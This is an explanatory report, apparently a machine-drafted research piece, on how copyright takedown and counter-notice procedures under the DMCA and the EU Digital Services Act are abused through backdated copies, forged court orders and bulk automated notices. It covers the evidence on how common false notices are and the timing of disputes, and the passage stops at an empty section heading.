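# How appeal and takedown procedures are gamed, and how to design appeal channels for AI systems that resist it

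## What an appeal procedure does and what counts as gaming it

Online services that host other people's material let outsiders demand its removal and let the people who posted it ask for it back. Many also let users contest a ban or a refused request. Some people use these procedures without a valid case. In the summer of 2026, YouTube took down the channel of Monitori, an independent news outlet in Georgia, after three accounts claimed copyright in three of its videos. One of the videos showed the Hermès handbags of a politician's wife. A reporter posing as a customer wrote to a claimant's address, and the man who replied confirmed that he had "terminated" the channel and said his agency charged $3,000 to $5,000 for the service. Once he learned who she was, he offered to withdraw the claims for $380 a video. YouTube restored the channel, according to OCCRP's *‘I terminated this channel’*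 (2026), an investigation by a network of journalists that includes Monitori.

### The steps of a dispute

A contestation procedure is any formal route for challenging a decision about content, an account, a request or a person. Under US copyright law, a takedown notice is a formal demand that a service remove content. The sender identifies the work and the offending copy, gives contact details and declares a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. The service then removes the material and tells the uploader. An uploader who thinks the removal was a mistake can send a counter-notice, after which the service restores the material unless the claimant sues.

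According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, no service has to comply with a takedown notice. A service that does comply keeps its safe harbour, its protection from liability for what users upload. The legal scholar Lydia Pallas Loren argued in the *Wake Forest Law Review* in 2011 that this arrangement encourages indiscriminate removal, because the service earns immunity by acting on the notice and no neutral party assesses whether the claim is true.

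Other disputes go through appeals, which are requests that a service or an outside body review a decision already made. In an internal appeal, the service reviews its own decision, such as deleting a post or refusing a question put to an AI model. In an outside review, an independent body such as a court reviews the decision. The European Union also has out-of-court bodies, which are organisations that national regulators have certified to review platform decisions. According to the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, users choose the body, usually pay little or nothing, and receive a decision that does not bind the platform.

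People can also go to these bodies after a platform rejects their removal demands, so a claimant with a false notice gets further hearings just as a wronged uploader does.

### Two ways to be wrong

Moderators can make two kinds of mistake in their initial decisions. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), a study of commercial moderation software, calls them over-moderation (treating acceptable content as hateful) and under-moderation (letting hateful content through). An appeal can correct these mistakes, but reviewers can also uphold a wrong decision or reverse a right one.

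A hypothetical example shows the trade-off. Suppose a service removes a million posts with 98% accuracy, so 20,000 removals are wrong. Half of the people whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, and so do 2% of the people whose posts broke the rules. Reviewers then face 10,000 appeals with merit and 19,600 without. If they judge 90% of each group correctly, they restore 9,000 permitted posts, leave 1,000 permitted posts down and put 1,960 prohibited posts back up.

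Now suppose the service tells reviewers to give appellants the benefit of the doubt, and they restore 95% of the lawful posts and 20% of the prohibited ones. That restores another 500 lawful posts and another 1,960 prohibited ones. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the posts contain. A service might accept it for jokes but not for instructions on making a weapon.

The largest group of errors in the example never reaches a reviewer, because 10,000 people who lost lawful posts did not appeal. Friction, meaning the effort, delay or money an appeal requires before anyone reviews it, makes that group bigger. Services use friction because it also discourages people with no case. Much of the design problem depends on how much it discourages each group, which has to be measured.

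Automation increases the number of both kinds of error, most simply by increasing the number of decisions. If a machine makes ten times as many decisions at the same accuracy, every figure in the example grows tenfold. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), a paper on measuring moderation quality, describes automated systems as deciding essentially every eligible item unless the law requires human involvement. Claimants have automated too. YouTube's Content ID, which matches uploads against rights holders' catalogues, processed 2.5 billion claims in 2025, most of them without human involvement, according to the company's transparency report as cited in Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026).

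Automated moderation can also favour removal. On Reddit, where volunteers and their bots moderate together, *The Gray Area* (2026) examined about 4.27 million moderation actions and classed 13.54% of them as part of disputed cases. Bots tended to remove comments pre-emptively, and human moderators, who had the authority to overrule the bots, were much more likely to reinstate comments. An appeal offers less protection when the second review relies on the same policy, training and tools as the first, which is how *Accounting for Trust and Safety* describes internal review.

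Appeals also do not show how often the first decision was wrong. The overturn rate is the share of decided appeals in which the original decision is reversed. In the first version of the example, it is 37%, although the service was wrong about only 2% of its removals, because people with a valid case were far more likely to appeal than people without one. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* argues that reversals can therefore be used to bound the number of errors but not to estimate it.

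Without appeals, reviewers would never mistakenly restore content that was rightly removed, but every wrongful removal would stand. Participants in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) considered some form of redress essential because moderation cannot be fully accurate at scale. One of them added that people will undermine a process if they do not believe it produces fair outcomes. If that is right, an appeal channel that shuts out people with valid complaints may drive some of them to game it.

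### Telling gaming from error

Gaming a procedure means using it to get what it yields while knowing that you have no valid case. The test is whether the person knew, when they filed, that a statement their claim depended on was false. US law draws a similar line. *I Want to File a Misrepresentation Claim*, guidance from the Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal for copyright disputes, limits misrepresentation claims to knowingly false statements.

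Reviewers cannot see what a filer knew, but fabrication leaves evidence of it. According to Press Gazette's *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world*, in 2023 several people copied articles from Byline Times, a British investigative site, published the copies under earlier dates and then accused the site of infringement. The false dates show that the filers acted deliberately. In the Monitori case, the evidence is a price list.

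Honest error is different from gaming. A photographer might send a takedown notice against a newspaper without knowing that her agency had sold it a licence. The test is whether she withdraws the notice when shown the licence. Withdrawal is weak evidence of honesty if the filer demands payment for it or makes the same "mistake" again the following week.

A weak but sincere filer has the facts right but reasons badly from them. The test is whether the filer disclosed the true facts and believed the conclusion, however poor the argument. A recent American ruling shows how forgiving this test can be. In September 2023, the public-access television station in Waltham, Massachusetts, sent takedown notices against fifteen videos by Channel 781, a group of volunteer journalists who had posted excerpts from the station's recordings of city meetings. Channel 781 sued, arguing that the station had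 never properly considered fair use, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying for purposes such as news reporting. The federal court ruled for the station.

*Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case* (Gedlu, 2026) gives the losing side's account of the decision, as Gedlu works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which represents Channel 781. The station's employee had read about fair use, watched a short video on it and sorted the clips accordingly. The court held that this established a sincere belief, and that the law does not require the belief to be reasonable. EFF objects that the station disliked the political use of its footage, and that so weak a standard makes the duty to consider fair use a formality. EFF plans to appeal.

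The objection is a reasonable criticism of the law, but it does not make the station's notices gaming, because a person can want to silence a critic and also believe that the critic infringed. The court had to decide whether the station owed damages, but a service deciding whether to keep a video up only has to judge whether the claim is valid. It can reject a weak notice without finding that the sender lied. The sender's state of mind matters when the service considers a penalty.

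When an overbroad claim is automated, there may be no state of mind to examine. In October 2026 YouTube removed Samantha Shokin's own recording of a traditional Bulgarian song after a claim by Media Nov Records, a company that advertises automated takedowns and AI-powered recognition. *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell* (Gault, 2026) reports that YouTube refused both of her counter-notices. Media Nov later asserted certain rights in the underlying music. Then, minutes after asking Shokin for proof of ownership, it withdrew the claim on the ground that the video had no views, although it had about 125,000. TechSpot's *AI music company claims copyright over musician's own recording* (2026) adds that the company never identified which work in its catalogue had triggered the complaint.

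None of this proves that anyone at Media Nov knew the claim was bad. It is more useful to judge such filers by whether a person looked at the item before the claim went out, and by what they do after learning that the software makes mistakes. A company that learns its tool flags other people's recordings and keeps running it unchanged can no longer plead ignorance, and its carelessness starts to become gaming.

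The European Union's *Digital Services Act* uses a separate test, based on the document itself. A notice or complaint is manifestly unfounded if a layperson could see, without any substantive analysis, that it has no basis. The platform doesn't have to investigate motives, and the test can catch careless automated filings as well as dishonest ones. It is weaker against good forgeries, because a backdated copy of a news article looks genuine to a layperson.

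### What an abuser can gain

People game a procedure because some step in it gives them something before anyone has established the truth. Four gains recur in this report.

- Removal of someone else's content. An entity calling itself DRF Corp got a Press Gazette investigation dropped from Google's search results in June 2026 by claiming that it copied a Reddit post about casinos, which was on an unrelated subject. Ponsford (2026), in *Spurious copyright claim sees second Press Gazette story removed from Google search*, records that Google had reinstated the article by 2 July.
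- Restoration of the abuser's own content. A hypothetical uploader of a pirated film swears in a counter-notice that the removal was a mistake, betting that the studio will not go to court.
- Delay. Several American broadcasters obtained the removal of McCain-Palin campaign videos weeks before the 2008 presidential election, and whatever their motives, a video that comes back after polling day has lost most of its use.
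- Information. A company that wants to unmask an anonymous critic could file a false notice and wait for the counter-notice, which must contain the critic's name, address and telephone number. A spammer could appeal one removal after another, changing a few words each time, to learn which phrases trip a filter.

The law makes the unmasking tactic possible. Section 512, as printed in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Law of the United States*, requires the service to promptly send the claimant a copy of the counter-notice. A critic who values anonymity more than the post may therefore not reply, and the false notice then succeeds.

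How much each side gains from delay depends on the interim status, meaning what happens to the content, account or request while the dispute is pending. Delay favours a false claimant if the disputed material stays down, and an uploader with no right to post it if it stays up. In the second case, even a hopeless appeal can bring the uploader a few more days of traffic.

People who make money by gaming a procedure usually do so through one of these gains. The man in the Monitori case sold removals to clients and then tried to sell restoration to the victim.

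### The two laws

Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which the US Congress passed in 1998, covers only copyright. Subsection (c) gives hosting services their safe harbour and sets out what a takedown notice must contain. Subsection (g) provides for counter-notices and for restoring removed material. Under subsection (f), anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material infringes copyright, or that it was removed by mistake, is liable for the resulting damage. Loren quotes Congress's aim of balancing a rapid response to infringement against users' interest in not losing material "without recourse".

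The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers all kinds of illegal content, as well as breaches of a service's own rules. In the text published by the Council of the European Union, Article 16 requires hosting services to let anyone report illegal content, and Article 17 requires them to give affected users reasons for a restriction. Three more articles apply to online platforms, which are hosting services that spread users' material to the public, but most small firms are exempt. Article 20 gives users and people who report content a free internal complaint system supervised by qualified staff. Article 21 lets them take disputes to out-of-court bodies. Article 23 requires platforms, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing notices or complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones.

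Under section 512(f), a person injured by a false notice must find the sender and bring a claim, which is hard when the sender used an invented name. Article 23 instead gives the job of dealing with abusers to the platform, which can see everything an account has filed.

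## False takedown requests and how common they are

Anyone can send a takedown notice under section 512, and a sender who gives a false name runs little risk. Some people use fraudulent notices to hide news reports, and some companies send careless ones in bulk. Nobody has a reliable figure for how many such notices are sent, because a service often learns that a notice was false only when someone challenges it, and researchers disagree about what counts as a bad notice.

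### What a notice must contain

Section 512(c)(3) asks the sender for six things:

1. a signature, on paper or electronic, from the copyright owner or someone authorised to act for the owner;
2. the name of the copyrighted work, or a representative list if there are many on one site;
3. the material to be removed, with enough information for the service to find it;
4. contact details;
5. a statement that the sender believes in good faith that neither the owner, the owner's agent nor the law permits the use;
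6. a statement that the information is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the sender is authorised to act for the owner.

The oath covers only the last of these claims, the one about authority. A person who copies a journalist's article and knowingly claims to own it commits perjury, but the oath doesn't cover a film studio's agent listing the wrong web page or ignoring fair use. Techdirt's *Copyright As Censorship* (2022) contrasts the uploader, who must swear to a counter-notice, with a claimant who needs only a good-faith belief. That omits the claimant's oath about authority, but the requirements are still unequal, because only the uploader must swear to a belief about the dispute itself (that the removal was a mistake).

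Nothing on the list requires the sender to provide evidence, such as the original work, a registration certificate or proof of identity. Courtney Radsch, who directs the Center for Media and Digital Governance at the Open Markets Institute, told Press Gazette that, as far as she could tell, nobody had enforced the criminal penalty in the cases of journalists she had followed.

A service can disregard a notice that falls well short of these requirements. But if the notice identifies the work, the material and the sender, the service has to make a reasonable attempt to get the missing parts. The statute therefore gives services much more reason to check that a notice is complete than to check that it is true.

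The law's procedure for notifying uploaders covers only material that a service hosts, so a search engine can remove a link without telling the publisher. Press Gazette learned from search specialists, not Google, that two of its articles had disappeared from Google's search results.

### Why services remove first

The safe harbour requires a host to respond "expeditiously" once a notice arrives, according to a court opinion on FindLaw, but the host does not have to look for infringement itself. It may lose its protection if it leaves an infringing file up, and US courts can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. The host is also protected from an uploader's claims when it removes a lawful file in good faith, as long as it follows the counter-notice procedure.

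Suppose a reviewer is 95% sure that a notice is false. If the service ignores it, there is still a one-in-twenty chance that the file infringes, and the owner could then sue. Removing the file does the service almost no harm, even though the removal is probably wrong. Investigating further takes staff time and may not benefit a small host.

Karaganis and Urban, two researchers who studied the system in the 2010s, noted that services can review the substance of a claim and decide according to their own tolerance for risk. Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, does so. Its trademark figures also suggest how a host acts when the law doesn't reward removal. Trademark law has no equivalent safe harbour or set notice procedure, so Automattic assesses whether each use infringes. In the second half of 2024, it removed something in response to only 57 of 1,044 trademark notices. The low rate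 is only suggestive, since anyone may mention a brand name and many of those notices may have been weak.

### What Cox v. Sony changed

In March 2026 the US Supreme Court reduced the legal risk of ignoring infringement notices. A monitoring company had notified Cox, an internet access provider, of more than 160,000 instances of alleged infringement linked to its subscribers' connections, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Music companies sued because Cox kept serving those customers. The Court ruled unanimously for Cox. It held that merely knowing some customers would infringe did not make Cox liable, because Cox had neither induced them to infringe nor provided a service tailored to infringement, according to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*.

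Sony had argued that such a rule would make the safe harbour pointless, since a service that faces no liability needs no protection from it. The majority replied that the DMCA only creates defences, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. Justice Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but wrote that the majority's reasoning "consigns the [DMCA's] safe harbor provision to obsolescence". In *Supreme Court Scales Back Copyright Contributory Liability for Online Services* (2026), the law firm Goodwin interprets the decision as covering social media and content platforms as well as access providers.

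If Sotomayor is right, services no longer have a legal reason to remove material first. Mass Law Blog likewise argues that a provider can now ignore notices without contributory liability (liability for helping someone else infringe) unless it actively promotes infringement. A host would then be free to reject false notices, but it could reject honest ones with the same legal protection.

The argument is strongest for access providers, and Plagiarism Today's *Supreme Court Rules for Cox, Weakens DMCA* (2026), by a consultant who sends and receives notices for clients, makes it mainly about them. Hosts face more legal risk because they store the files, and a court can still hold a company vicariously liable if it profits directly from infringement that it has the power to stop. White & Case's *The Cox effect* therefore advises online marketplaces to keep responding promptly to notices. In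 one early case after the ruling, a court let a photographer's claims against Twitter proceed because he alleged that the company had received notice of specific works and ignored it. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit concludes from that case and another that hosts who fail to act on concrete notices may still face viable claims, at least at the start of a lawsuit.

Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* predicts that most services will keep following the DMCA for the extra protection. This seems the better forecast for hosts and search engines, which already have the staff and software to process notices and would gain little from testing the new rule in court. Microsoft's figures for Bing show no mass refusal so far. In the first half of 2026, which includes the ruling, Microsoft accepted 99.71% of the 254.7 million web addresses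 listed in valid copyright requests.

### Backdated copies

In the most common documented fraud, the kind used against Byline Times, the sender backdates a copy of an article and claims that the original infringes it. A reviewer who compares the two pages finds identical text, and the copy appears to be older. The sender often deletes the copy afterwards so that the story disappears.

Most of what is known about this fraud comes from Lumen, a Harvard research project that collects takedown notices from Google and other companies. An early Lumen study examined 42 such notices and found that the tactic had been growing since 2013. The Wall Street Journal found more false notices in 2020. In one case, someone took over a Colorado woman's abandoned LiveJournal page, posted backdated articles in Russian about a businessman with alleged links to organised crime, and used them to request the takedown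 of a Ukrainian investigative report. According to Harvard Law School, Google restored 52,000 links after the newspaper shared its findings.

In April 2022 Lumen reported a much larger set of notices that appeared to be deliberate fraud. Its research fellow Shreya Tewari had identified almost 34,000 of them, received between June 2019 and January 2022. According to Techdirt, 30 senders filed them against 550 domains, mostly those of news sites. The targeted articles generally concerned allegations of corruption, sexual harassment and other misconduct against the same set of people.

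A second post followed that August, and together the two posts covered more than 89,000 notices, according to the third in the series, Lumen's *A Russian oligarch is still trying to erase himself from the internet*. The third post began with a web address, newsy24.net, that closely resembled one from the previous set, newsy24.ru. According to the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, newsy24.ru began redirecting visitors to newsy24.net in May 2022. The two sites looked almost the same and carried similar articles.

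This led the researcher to another 5,493 notices, all targeting material about one Russian oligarch. The new site was still active and had sent Google 1,312 notices since 22 July 2022. The researcher read 500 notices chosen at random, and every one targeted a page about alleged crimes. Some of the supposed originals may also have been planted. Several had the same text under different titles, and the researcher suspected that a network of sites was working together to bury one genuine article.

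The evidence for fraud here is strong but circumstantial. Lumen could not question the senders, and the oligarch's benefit from the notices does not prove that he ordered them. But the combination of false dates, linked websites and thousands of notices about the same few people makes an innocent explanation unlikely.

Masson, a law student writing for a Canadian university's blog, reports that 99.2% of the attempts in the April set failed, which leaves about 300 removals. The tactic can still be worthwhile, because freelancers advertise takedown notices for as little as €20 each and senders can target the same page repeatedly. Pedro Dias, a former Google search quality specialist, told Press Gazette that if a business files 1,000 automated claims and ten succeed, it has won.

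Counting the articles that survive online can also understate the damage. Qurium's *Dark Ops Undercovered* analysed complaints connected to Eliminalia, a Spanish reputation-management firm, and found that 72% of them had left the article online, but such an article can still be almost impossible to find if Google has dropped the link.

A few false notices can make a small publisher lose much more than one article. US law requires services to close the accounts of repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. Mike Burgersburg wrote critically about cryptocurrency on the newsletter service Substack. In 2022 a site called UNFT News copied several of his posts and then accused him of copying them. According to Masson, the notices triggered Substack's repeat-infringer policy, and Burgersburg temporarily lost his whole blog after he missed the deadline to respond.

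The fraud has continued. *The invisible campaign to censor the internet* (Tax Policy Associates, February 2024), written by the target of one such notice, described 180 identical notices from companies that apparently did not exist. Lumen's *Takedowns* later identified a coordinated and possibly automated campaign against articles about a Russian Olympian. The DRF entity that got a Press Gazette investigation removed from Google's results has filed more than 10,000 requests.

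### Forged court orders

Besides making false copyright claims, some people have forged court orders to get material removed, hoping that nobody at the service would check. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects American services from most claims over their users' defamatory statements, so they can usually leave such statements up. But The Volokh Conspiracy's *Nevada Lawyer Accused of Complicity in Forging a Court Order* explains that many services remove material if they see a court order that finds it unlawful, even an order addressed to somebody else.

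The legal scholar Eugene Volokh began investigating these schemes in 2016 and described them in *Shenanigans (Internet Takedown Edition)*, published in the *Utah Law Review* in 2021. He wrote that their size and brazenness surprised him. Of about 700 court orders, nearly 200 were suspect and 80 were confirmed forgeries, according to Harvard Law School. Someone later sent Google a copyright notice claiming to own Volokh's article, as he recounts in *Someone Trying to Vanish My Article About People Trying to Vanish Articles*.

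A forged court order is easier to expose than a false copyright notice, though it may look more authoritative. A reviewer can look up the case number or call the court clerk. Most copyright claims have no comparable record, because authors own the copyright in an article as soon as they write it, without registering it.

### Measuring the share of bad notices

The best-known estimate, from *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016), uses data from 2013. The study combined interviews with an examination of actual notices. Its analysis of automated notices used a representative sample of 1,800 requests from the 108 million that Google Search received over six months, according to the entry *Karaganis and Urban (2015)* in Copyright Evidence, a catalogue of copyright research.

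In 4.2% of the requests, the targeted page did not match the work the sender claimed to own. At that rate, the total for the whole period would be about 4.5 million mismatched requests. The more widely quoted figure is that about 30% of requests were questionable, or 28% according to TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”*. That figure also includes notices with formatting faults, notices about matters the DMCA does not cover, and notices aimed at possible fair use.

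Another part of the project looked at notices from smaller rights holders. Copyright Evidence's summary, *Urban, Schofield and Karaganis (2017b)*, reports that automated senders mostly had trouble identifying the work, while small senders mostly had weak underlying claims. Karaganis told TorrentFreak that human senders were even worse on average, and that the trouble with automation was that it produced too many notices for people to review properly.

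Supporters of stronger copyright enforcement criticised how others used the 30% figure. They objected that a questionable notice can still target a pirated film. That is correct, so the figure does not measure the share of wrongful removals, let alone fraud. They also objected that almost all the automated notices went to Google Search, where a removal hides a link but leaves the file in place. This objection is also valid, because hosts of blogs or software receive different complaints from different people.

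The 4.2% figure is more reliable, since it depends on a plain comparison between the claimed work and the targeted page. With 1,800 requests, random sampling error is only about one percentage point either way. But the figure measures mismatches, most of them presumably accidental, and would miss a well-made fraud such as a backdated copy, which matches its target perfectly. Urban and colleagues issued an updated version in 2017 with minor corrections and still reported surprisingly high percentages of questionable notices from both people and software.

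In the mid-2010s, Automattic classed about 10% of the copyright notices it received as abusive. It defines an abusive notice as one that targets fair use or material that can't be copyrighted, or misrepresents who owns the work, even if the notice is complete in form. TorrentFreak (2020) reports that the company had processed 75,837 requests since 2014 and rejected more than two-thirds of them. The rejection rate is much higher than the abuse rate, which is a reason not to treat every rejected notice as dishonest. Even a notice that meets Automattic's definition of abuse may be honest, because a sender can sincerely misjudge fair use.

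In 2019, Ibosiola and colleagues studied complaints covering more than a billion web addresses. They found that most complainants used the system only occasionally, while some bulk senders specialised in particular kinds of site. They describe who complains and what happens to the targeted domains, but they don't estimate what share of the claims were false.

### Five billion requests a year

All these figures predate a large increase in requests. Google Search processed more than five billion removal requests in 2025, counting each reported web address as one, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*. Google removed about 54% of the addresses. Another 35% were not yet in its index, and it blocked them from appearing later. About 8% repeated earlier requests, and Google took no action on roughly 3%.

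That 3% covers about 150 million addresses that Google declined to remove. It isn't an estimate of false requests either, because it leaves out every false request that Google accepted. TorrentFreak notes that Google is typically good at spotting mistaken requests against sites with a certain audience and reputation, such as Wikipedia or the New York Times. A small investigative outlet gets less protection from this check.

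Most of the addresses came from one company, Link-Busters, which works for major book publishers. It reported 3.2 billion, mostly on sites that distribute pirated books, and has a good record of accuracy. Google has told Press Gazette that the vast majority of its DMCA removals come from reporters with a record of valid requests. Even so, fraud can still be a serious problem for journalists. If one request in ten thousand were fraudulent, there would be 500,000 fraudulent requests a year, several times the number of fraudulent notices in Lumen's first two posts.

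For this reason, an average over all requests is a poor measure of the risk to any particular publisher. A more useful figure would be the share of false claims among notices against news articles, or among notices from first-time senders. Neither share can be calculated from Google's overall figures.

The *Transparency Report* of Cloudflare, a hosting and network services company, records 124,872 copyright reports about hosted content in the first half of 2025, up from 11,508 in the previous six months. Cloudflare acted on 54,357 of them, or 44%, compared with Bing's 99.71%. The two rates can't be compared as measures of honesty, because Cloudflare commonly takes no action when a report is incomplete or invalid, or when it has already dealt with the content. Microsoft also leaves non-compliant requests out of its count.

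### Notices written by AI

Generative AI has made plausible notices easier to write. Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026), which covers the second half of 2025, describes monitoring companies that use AI to file reports in bulk. One of them, Enforcity, sent large volumes of AI-generated notices about content that did not exist on Automattic's services. Automattic's staff processed 838 Enforcity reports that they could not act on.

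Automattic says Enforcity and a handful of other companies kept filing takedown notices after it had repeatedly told them it did not host the material. It suspects that clients pay these companies per report, whether or not the report is valid. If so, they are gaming the procedure. The notices don't remove any lawful posts, but they take up staff time that Automattic would otherwise spend on genuine complaints.

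AI can also produce the copy that a false claim depends on. Fraudsters once had to paste an article word for word, but now they can have a model rewrite or translate the article, or imitate a song. Such a claim would be hard to check. In Samantha Shokin's dispute with Media Nov Records, for example, outsiders still cannot tell whether an AI-made version, an older recording or a matching error triggered the claim.

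Rewriting also causes problems for honest owners. After Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, in March 2026, a developer used OpenAI's Codex to help rewrite its core in another language. heise online's *Claude Code Leak* reports that the new version's creators said it contained none of Anthropic's files. A reviewer looking for matching text would find little, and still wouldn't know whether the rewrite infringed.

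People can exploit other laws in the same way without AI. Automattic reports that lawyers and private individuals have cited the DSA and the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, to demand the removal of allegedly defamatory posts. Those claims often depend on whether a statement is fact or opinion, which a host is poorly placed to judge. Automattic says it routinely resists such demands when they threaten free expression.

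### Anthropic's overbroad takedown

The Claude Code leak also led to a large wrongful takedown without any sign of bad faith. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reported that on 31 March 2026 a packaging mistake exposed nearly 2,000 files and 500,000 lines of code. Within hours, people had posted copies on the code-sharing site GitHub.

Anthropic sent GitHub a takedown notice that named one repository, or project folder, and nearly 100 forks, which are copies made by other users. The notice also alleged that all or most of the forks infringed to the same extent as the original. Because of that allegation, GitHub disabled a network of about 8,100 repositories, according to Ars Technica. Many of them were legitimate forks of code that Anthropic had made public.

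One belonged to a developer known as Theo, whose copy contained no leaked code, only a small edit of his own. The technology writer Gergely Orosz called the episode DMCA abuse. In a reply quoted by PiunikaWeb (2026), Anthropic's side said it was unintentional and the company was working with GitHub to fix it. GitHub restored the legitimate forks, and Anthropic limited its claims to just under a hundred repositories.

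Judged by what the sender knew, this was an error. Anthropic owned the leaked code, had nothing to gain from disabling copies of its public code, and corrected the mistake within days. Anthropic was still careless to make an allegation about thousands of repositories it had not listed, and GitHub made the damage worse by acting on the whole network. The perjury clause would not have deterred the mistake. It only makes senders swear that they are entitled to act for the owner of the code, which Anthropic was. The oath did not cover what Anthropic alleged about other people's forks.

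## Counter-notices and what happens while a dispute is pending

GitHub restored the legitimate forks of Claude Code within days because Anthropic agreed to narrow its claim. An uploader whose accuser won't back down can file a counter-notice under section 512(g), and the material then goes back up unless the accuser sues. The material stays offline in the meantime, and dishonest people on both sides can exploit the wait.

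### Section 512(g) step by step

The U.S. Code's *Title 17* sets out the procedure for material that a service hosts:

1. The host removes the material after a takedown notice and promptly takes reasonable steps to tell the uploader.
2. The uploader sends a signed counter-notice. It identifies the material and where it appeared, and states under penalty of perjury a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake or a misidentification.
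3. In the same document, the uploader gives a name, address and telephone number, agrees to accept legal papers from the claimant and consents to the jurisdiction of the federal court for that address. Uploaders outside the United States consent to any federal district where the host can be found.
4. The host promptly sends the claimant a copy and says that it will restore the material in 10 business days.
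5. The host restores the material 10 to 14 business days after it received the counter-notice, unless the claimant first reports having filed a lawsuit to stop the infringement.

Consenting to jurisdiction matters most to people abroad. Someone in Warsaw who signs a counter-notice gives up the argument that an American court has no power over them. The law firm Vondran Legal uses a 2018 case that Epic Games brought over YouTube videos to explain how a counter-notice can amount to consent to be sued in California.

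Staying silent doesn't guarantee anonymity either. Under section 512(h), a claimant can ask a court clerk for a subpoena ordering the host to identify the uploader, and the clerk must issue it if the request is in proper form. The claimant has to swear that the purpose is to identify an infringer and that the information will be used only to protect copyright. A false claimant would therefore have to lie to a court to learn the uploader's identity this way, but not to learn it from a counter-notice.

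The fifth step is also weaker than it looks. A host that refuses to restore the material loses only its protection against claims by the uploader, and Urban and colleagues found that many hosts' terms of service already say they don't have to restore anything. Some hosts they interviewed worried more about being sued for restoring a file than for leaving it down.

### How each side uses the clock

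A false claimant keeps the material offline for the whole waiting period without doing anything after the first notice. The period lasts 10 to 14 business days, or about two to three weeks, and starts only when the host receives the counter-notice. If the uploader needs four days to notice the removal and write a reply, the material is offline for roughly 18 to 24 days. One company told Urban and colleagues that the wait was "an eternity on the Internet" for small businesses and political speech. At the time, some services were removing material within minutes of a notice.

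A claimant who wants to keep a video down longer can start a legal action. YouTube's *Respond to a counter notification* lists the evidence of legal action that the company accepts, including a lawsuit or a claim before the Copyright Claims Board, and the video stays down while the action is pending. Filing with the Board costs less than suing in federal court, so extending a removal this way is cheaper than it once was. But the claimant has to make the accusation before a tribunal, which most fraudsters who use invented names would want to avoid.

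The same period can be too short for an honest owner. A lawyer has to investigate the facts before filing in federal court, and the owner of an American work must register the copyright before suing. The Supreme Court held in 2019 that the owner can't sue until the Copyright Office has acted on the application. A photographer who has never registered her pictures may therefore run out of time even if she can afford a lawyer.

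An infringer who lives far away can exploit the counter-notice process. In an example one enforcement agent gave Urban and colleagues, a Ukrainian teenager uploads a newly released film, then claims in a counter-notice to hold the worldwide distribution rights. The studio has ten days to decide whether to sue him in Ukraine, and if it doesn't, the film goes back up. The agent said this had happened "a couple times".

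The U.S. Copyright Office's 2020 report on section 512 described the waiting period after a counter-notice as both too long for lawful speech to stay down and too short for a copyright owner to prepare a case. It suggested that Congress consider dispute resolution outside the federal courts. Mozilla had proposed letting a service restore material immediately when it has good cause. This would help most in obvious cases, such as a notice from a fake company, but a host that fears liability for restoring files would probably rarely do so.

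### Why so few people file

When Urban and colleagues interviewed services and rights holders in the mid-2010s, only one respondent reported receiving more than a handful of counter-notices a year. Many received none, including some large services that handled thousands of takedown notices.

Counter-notices have become more common on YouTube. In 2025, uploaders contested 9.9% of removals requested through the public webform, or just over 267,000, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. The rate was 7.5% in the second half of 2023. For that same period, YouTube reported rates of 1.8% for its Copyright Match Tool and 1.5% for its Enterprise Webform, both of which have restricted access.

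Most of these counter-notices never reach the claimant. For removals in late 2023, YouTube forwarded 21.4% of them and rejected 75.8%. The rejected ones lacked something the law requires or didn't explain why the uploader had a right to the material. In one of YouTube's examples, the uploader wrote "I gave credit to the copyright owner", but giving credit doesn't amount to having permission. If YouTube forwarded the same share in 2025, about 57,000 of the 267,000 reached the claimant.

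Counter-notices may be rare because most takedown notices are correct and most uploaders know it. The differences between YouTube's tools fit this explanation, since the public webform attracts both the most attempted abuse and the most counter-notices. But large media companies are more likely to use the restricted tools, and uploaders may be more afraid to challenge those companies.

One service told Urban and colleagues that counter-notices were irrelevant in nearly all cases because the language of a typical takedown notice frightened users. Several services hesitated to encourage users to reply even to clearly invalid notices, because a user who replied might face a media company's lawyers and the risk of heavy statutory damages. A rights holder agreed that the two sides were badly matched in a lawsuit.

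Users who aren't afraid to reply may not know enough to do so. The services said that the typical target understood little copyright law and could not estimate the risk of replying, and YouTube's rejection rate is consistent with this. Paying a lawyer for that estimate makes little sense if the video earns nothing.

Giving an address can also be dangerous. One service described cases in which allegedly abusive ex-husbands tried to learn where their ex-wives lived by filing copyright complaints against pictures the women had posted. It suggested letting a proxy contest the claim and accept legal responsibility without revealing the user's identity to the claimant. This would prevent claimants from using complaints to unmask users, while still giving an honest copyright owner someone to sue.

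In *Does 512(f) Apply Differently to Counternotices Compared to Takedown Notices?*, the law professor Goldman recalls filing a counter-notice over a document on Scribd, a document-sharing site. He found it stressful even though he was confident of his case, because he was inviting a lawsuit in a court that might be unfriendly. He thinks most people who understand the risks might rationally accept a bogus takedown.

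Users reply to notices more often when more is at stake. One service that closed accounts after three notices told Urban and colleagues that people typically ignored the first two but were much keener to contest the third. Some of the ignored notices may have been false, so a service that treats silence as an admission could count false accusations towards closing an account.

### Evidence of false counter-notices

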